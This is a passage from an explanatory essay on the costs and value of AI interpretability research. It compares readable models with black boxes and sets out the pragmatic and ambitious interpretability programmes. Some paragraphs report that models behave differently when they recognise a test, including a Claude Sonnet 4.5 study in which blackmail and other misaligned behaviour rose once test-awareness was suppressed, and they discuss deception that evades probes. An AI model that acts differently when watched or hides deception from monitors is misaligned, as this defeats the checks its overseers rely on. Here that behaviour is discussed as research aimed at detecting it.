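The readable model gives up the $1 million of accuracy, but suppose that people who read it find the fault 80% of the time. That saves $1.6 million on average, so the readable model beats an unexplained black box by $0.6 million here, and would beat it for any accuracy gain below $1.6 million. The lender does better by explaining the black box only if q is above 60%. A project with a q of 40% would therefore be worthwhile for a lender already committed to the black box, but a waste of money for one that could still switch to the readable model.

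The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Research breaks even at | Gain above which the unexplained black box beats the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $1.6 million |
| The fault has a 2% chance | Never | $0.32 million |
| The fault costs $100 million | 6% | $8 million |
| Only developers see the explanations | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Readers find the fault 40% of the time | 30% | $0.8 million |
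| The readable model costs $0.5 million more to build | 30% | $1.1 million |

The results depend most on the chance and cost of a hidden fault, which are the hardest numbers to estimate. The last row reflects Doboszewski and Elder's point that matching a black box's accuracy with a readable model takes a lot of specialist knowledge. The lender should also consider spending the $0.4 million on more tests. If a clean test result doesn't make staff overconfident, testing breaks even when it finds the fault 20% of the time, the same rate as for explanations that only developers see.

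A calculation for one user can greatly understate the value of the research. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, each with the same costs as the lender, and the model's developer studies it once for all of them. The expected loss is now $200 million and the study still costs $0.4 million, so it breaks even if q is 0.2%. If every hospital also shows the explanations to its staff, misplaced trust costs another $20 million and the break-even point rises to 10.2%. These figures assume that all the hospitals have the same fault. If each had its own model, they could share the method but would have to pay separately to apply it.

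The developer may not find the research worthwhile. If a fault costs patients $18 million and the developer $2 million, the developer's own expected loss is $0.2 million, which is less than the research costs. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) argues that suppliers and customers of AI systems often ignore such harms to others, and that regulators must therefore step in to get a socially worthwhile level of explanation.

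### Published estimates

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, called research on the economics of explanations "sparse". The best-known attempt to put a price on readability measures it in lost accuracy instead of money. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat a model as something a person learns in steps, such as one multiplier of a linear model at a time. They then look for the most accurate model that is easy enough to learn:

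minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

Here c(m) is the error of model m, L(m) measures how hard the model is to read, and ℓ is the most difficulty the user will accept. Solving the problem for every value of ℓ gives a curve showing how much each additional step improves accuracy.

In one toy example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight. Its error is 2.04 with no inputs, 1.13 with the height term and 0.25 with both terms. The weight term has a negative multiplier because, among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. Someone who learned that term first would have an error of 4.74, since on its own the term implies that heavier children are younger. The order in which people learn the parts of a model can therefore affect how easily they understand it. To use a curve of these errors in the lender's calculation, someone would still have to decide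 what an error costs.

*Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) puts the comparison in money, for models that predict machine faults so that engineers can repair a part before it breaks. In one published comparison, 99.9% of a neural network's alarms for a certain engine fault were correct, compared with 64.7% for a linear model. Suppose a repair costs $5,000 and a breakdown $10,000, and both models catch the same 647 faults. The network saves about $3.24 million, while the linear model saves only $1.47 million because it also raises 353 false alarms. But if the linear model's multipliers helped engineers find the cause of each fault and cut the cost of a repair by 35.3%, it would save as much as the network.

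The linear model would have to reach the 35.3%, and nobody has measured whether it does. Hughes and colleagues also show that in some cases no saving on repairs is large enough. In a simulation with 300 components, the less accurate model could not match the black box if a repair cost less than 22% as much as a breakdown, even if explanations made repairs free. When breakdowns are that expensive, most of the cost comes from the ones a model fails to predict, and cheaper repairs don't reduce that cost.

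Money laundering may be a similar case. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* cites estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1% to 2% of world economic output and that authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks have given the need for explanations as one reason they don't use more accurate AI systems to detect these transfers. Even a small improvement in detection could be worth more than a readable model, and a detailed public explanation could help criminals avoid detection.

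The most direct evidence against insisting on simple models comes from an economic study of lending, *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021). It considers a regulator who wants something different from the lender, such as fewer differences in approval rates between groups. The regulator can require a model simple enough to read in full, or allow a complex one and set limits based on a short summary of it. The paper proves that requiring a simple model is best only if the regulator and lender want very different things or the simple model loses little accuracy.

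They then tested this with boosted trees that used more than 500 inputs from credit records. Without regulation, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A rule based on a general summary of the model cut the gap to 0.9 points, and a rule based on the variables most closely related to group differences nearly eliminated it. Requiring a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably less accurate. But the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, and an EBM with all the inputs might have lost much less accuracy. The stronger lesson is that an explanation designed to answer the regulator's question worked better than one designed to describe the model's average behaviour, which is what most general-purpose tools do.

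### No accuracy gain: better readable models

When the accuracy gain is close to zero, as it was on most of the credit data, the readable model in the invented example is worth up to $1.6 million more than the black box, less any extra cost of building it. Research money should then go to making readable models cheaper to build and easier to read, except where a black box is already in wide use and its owners won't replace it.

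Researchers also need to check whether people can read these models. In a small study, 25 people answered questions about a model that predicts bicycle rentals. They got only 34% right when the model was a GAM with terms for pairs of inputs, drawn as heat maps. More experienced participants did no better with the heat maps than novices. If the intended users misread a model, they would find the lender's fault less than 80% of the time.

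Readable models are also easier to copy. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) warns that an attacker could reconstruct one from a small number of queries, and that companies may keep black boxes for this reason. It proposes giving each applicant a complete and faithful explanation without revealing the rest of the model. Society loses less from copying than the company does, because the competitor gains some of what the company loses, but the risk of copying may still determine which model the company uses.

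### A moderate gain: using the black box to improve a readable model

On data like the coupon offers, a GAM probably loses accuracy because it leaves out combinations of inputs. A person choosing which combinations to add faces a long list, since 23 inputs form 1,771 groups of three alone. Researchers can use the black box to shorten the list.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) first give a data set to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. For each case, a second program hides different sets of inputs and records how TabPFN's prediction changes, which shows which inputs matter in combination. The method adds the few combinations that come up most often across all cases to an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which then learns its own terms from the data. TabPFN is used only to choose the combinations,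 so the final model has no black-box part.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small data sets against the EBM's usual way of choosing pairs. Among nine selection methods, theirs had an average rank of 3.5 on regression tasks and 3.1 on classification tasks, where lower is better. The usual method averaged 4.6 and 3.8. On one collection of regression tasks, an EBM with four of the suggested combinations had an average rank of about 2.3 among six models, better than the boosted trees (3.3) but worse than TabPFN (1.6). Ranks don't show how large the differences were. That comparison also had no EBM with pairs chosen the usual way, so it doesn't show how much of the lead over boosted trees came from TabPFN's suggestions.

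*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes CALM, a method that aims for a model with no heat maps. CALM first trains a black box, usually boosted trees. For each input, it then checks whether the input's effect on the black box's predictions depends on other circumstances. If so, it splits the data by those circumstances and fits a separate curve to each part. In the bicycle data, for example, the hour of the day gets one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the first adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the second subtracts 122. An ordinary GAM would average the two into a single curve that was wrong on both kinds of day.

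On data sets where boosted trees beat a GAM, CALM used about eight extra curves to close a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. An EBM with pairwise interactions was more accurate than CALM on eight of the 14 regression tasks, so CALM gives up some accuracy to stay readable. In the bicycle study, people answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves, 20 points more than with heat maps, but everyone saw the two models in the same order.

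Recovering about a third of the accuracy gain can change which model the lender should choose. If the gain in the invented example were $2 million instead of $1 million, the unexplained black box would be a better choice than the readable model. If a hybrid method recovered 37% of that gain, the black box's advantage would shrink to $1.26 million, and the readable model would be the better choice, provided the added curves didn't make the fault harder to see. The hybrid method can't recover a combination that the black box failed to learn. It also doesn't help with language, where there is no readable model to improve.

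### A large gain and no readable rival: the pragmatic programme

Language model researchers agree that they have to study the black box itself, but disagree about how. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a "proxy task" on which it can measure progress today. For that goal, the proxy task could be to take a current model that recognises tests and make it behave during them as it would in ordinary use.

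The team tries the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and fitting a probe, and develops a new method only after these fail. Researchers may also explore a model out of curiosity, but usually for about two weeks, after which they should have a testable prediction.

The team adopted this approach after a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it had judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough or what a better one would make possible. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on tasks where a simpler method could do better.

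Their main example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers changed the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model to do this. Google DeepMind thinks it unlikely that the change to the activations itself caused the misbehaviour.

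One risk of the approach is that researchers will do well on the task without achieving its goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states that it is about to lie. It could get a perfect score on obvious lies and fail on a model that was trying to deceive people. Judging every project by its score could also lead funders to drop work that taught researchers something important about a model but didn't beat a simple baseline.

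One commenter on the essay objects to planning research around its expected effects at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would probably have done worse work if they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. The team replies that some researchers should work without planning for effects, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. Another commenter adds that most progress comes from small improvements.

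The Sonnet work gives the critic some support. According to Google DeepMind, it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was talking to real users. Nobody had set out to increase blackmail, and that would have been a bad target, since researchers could have reached it by making the model worse. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result but not very helpful for finding one. His team also had early access to new models, in which surprising behaviour was easier to find, so its success may not be a good guide for researchers elsewhere.

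### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared the same month. Gao wants to understand fully how neural networks work, and compares the two programmes to two ways of fixing software. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to inspect everything the program does. Using the debugger often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. If people know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

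Gao thinks this programme can measure its progress too. One test replaces activations with values predicted from a written explanation. Goodfire later ran a test of this kind on its neuron descriptions. Another test removes everything outside a circuit, the group of components thought to produce a behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour remains. Current methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter over time.

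The main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this by training new, small models designed to have simple circuits. Their result therefore shows that researchers can build a language model that is easier to understand, but it is weaker evidence that they can understand an existing one. Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to apply what researchers learn from it to larger models.

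The strongest criticism in the comments, like Hendrycks and Hiscott's, starts from the size of the networks. Nobody could hold a full explanation of one in their head. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. Removing a component to see what it does can also mislead researchers, since other components may take over its job and make it look unimportant. The critic asks how researchers' work differs from the pragmatic programme if they settle for answers that are probably right.

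Gao hopes that recurring patterns will make large networks easier to describe. Researchers found many such patterns in image models, but the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles on reverse-engineering networks, reported in 2023 that superposition made them much harder to find in language models. If Cammarata is right that superposition is less common than people thought, it may be less of an obstacle than it seemed.

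Another commenter argues that the ambitious programme would be more valuable if it succeeded. If developers train a model until a simple probe no longer detects deception, the model may still deceive in ways the probe misses. Developers who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly, and deception might be harder to hide from a full explanation than from one probe. The commenter thinks useful results could take ten years and a great deal of work by AI systems.

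The two programmes differ less than their names suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts full understanding as one bet among several, and Gao agrees that research needs measurable results. They disagree about which results count as progress. The team would judge Gao's work by what people can do with it, while Gao would count a better explanation of a small model even if it had no immediate use.

A simple expected-value calculation can't resolve this. If full understanding would prevent $10 billion of harm, the programme is worth $100 million at a 1% chance of success and $10 million at a 0.1% chance, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two chances. A funder could instead pay in stages, using Gao's milestone to decide whether to continue. If researchers can't explain a model the size of GPT-1 well enough to pass a strict version of the tests, funders have little reason to pay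 for the same work on models thousands of times larger. Pragmatic projects should get most of the money intended to make current models safer, because funders can find out within months whether those projects work.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposes a rule that fits both programmes. A project should either show growing usefulness on some task or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. The author would still fund some very speculative projects.

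### What a project should report

A funder comparing proposals first needs to know how much accuracy the black box adds. Researchers who propose to explain eCART, the hospital warning score, should start by fitting an EBM to the same inputs and reporting the difference in accuracy on patients from later years and other hospitals. If the EBM catches nearly as many deteriorations, the hospital can use it instead and the project can stop. For a language model, researchers should similarly report how well a simpler system or a person does the same task.

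The researchers should next compare their method with the cheapest alternative. For eCART, that could be changing one entry in a patient's record and rerunning the model. Both methods should get the same time and money, including the staff time needed to use them. A new method that does no better should not receive more funding just because it examines the model's internals.

The project also needs a test that could show its explanations to be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for claims that other people can reproduce, that make predictions and that evidence could refute. Selbæk and Hammer, for example, added a basic check after finding, while writing their software, that reading LIME's results from the wrong place reversed the direction of every effect. They now run LIME on a model whose output always rises with a certain input, and check that the explanation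 shows a positive effect for that input.

Finally, the researchers should measure an outcome that people care about. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to estimate in advance the most that an explanation could improve a decision. Their upper limit is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

R(X) is the average result of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the inputs, and R(∅) is the average result of one who knows only how common each outcome is. An explanation is computed from the inputs and the model's prediction, so it adds no information about the patient. It can only help people use the information they already have. If Δ is small, even a perfect explanation can't help much, and the experiment isn't worth running.

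In one of their examples, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. Using patient records and chest X-rays, they estimate a Δ of 0.12, about a quarter of the score without the inputs, so there is room for explanations to help. They also recommend measuring how people decide without explanations, since an explanation adds little if people already use the information in it. People largely did so in the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, and the calculation would have predicted the disappointing results.

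The method can also show whether a poor result comes from the explanation or from how people use it. Guo and colleagues gave a language model features from a sparse autoencoder and asked it to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information needed for the task, but even with five, the judge's accuracy rose by only four percentage points. Better training for the judge would have been more useful than more features.

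Fake explanations are another important control. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by seven, so most of the benefit may not have come from the explanation's content. For eCART, the final measure would be how many serious faults the researchers found and fixed or, better still, how many patients avoided intensive care as a result.

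### Who pays for the research

Governments, AI companies and specialist firms all fund this work, but the amounts are harder to find than the funders. DARPA supported eleven teams between 2017 and 2021. European Union grants, including one from its Horizon Europe research programme, helped fund CALM, but the paper doesn't say how much they provided. The UK's AI Security Institute employs at least one researcher, Ayonrinde, who works on the theory of mechanistic interpretability and wrote with Jaburi about what makes an explanation faithful to a network.

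Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have interpretability researchers. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, had five people in late 2025, though Anthropic also had other interpretability researchers. If each of the five cost $1 million a year including computing, an invented figure used for scale, the team would cost $5 million a year. If a model had a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would do $1 billion of harm, the team would cover that cost with a 5% chance of finding the fault in time.

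Goodfire, which sells interpretability to other companies, argues in *on optimism for interpretability* that engineers can make even the most advanced AI systems understandable. Such a company can charge customers for finding faults in their models. It can less easily charge for a general method that anyone can copy, or for showing customers that they could replace their models with free, readable ones. Public funders therefore have most reason to pay for shared methods, fair comparisons with readable models, and studies whose results may disappoint companies that sell black boxes or explanations of them.
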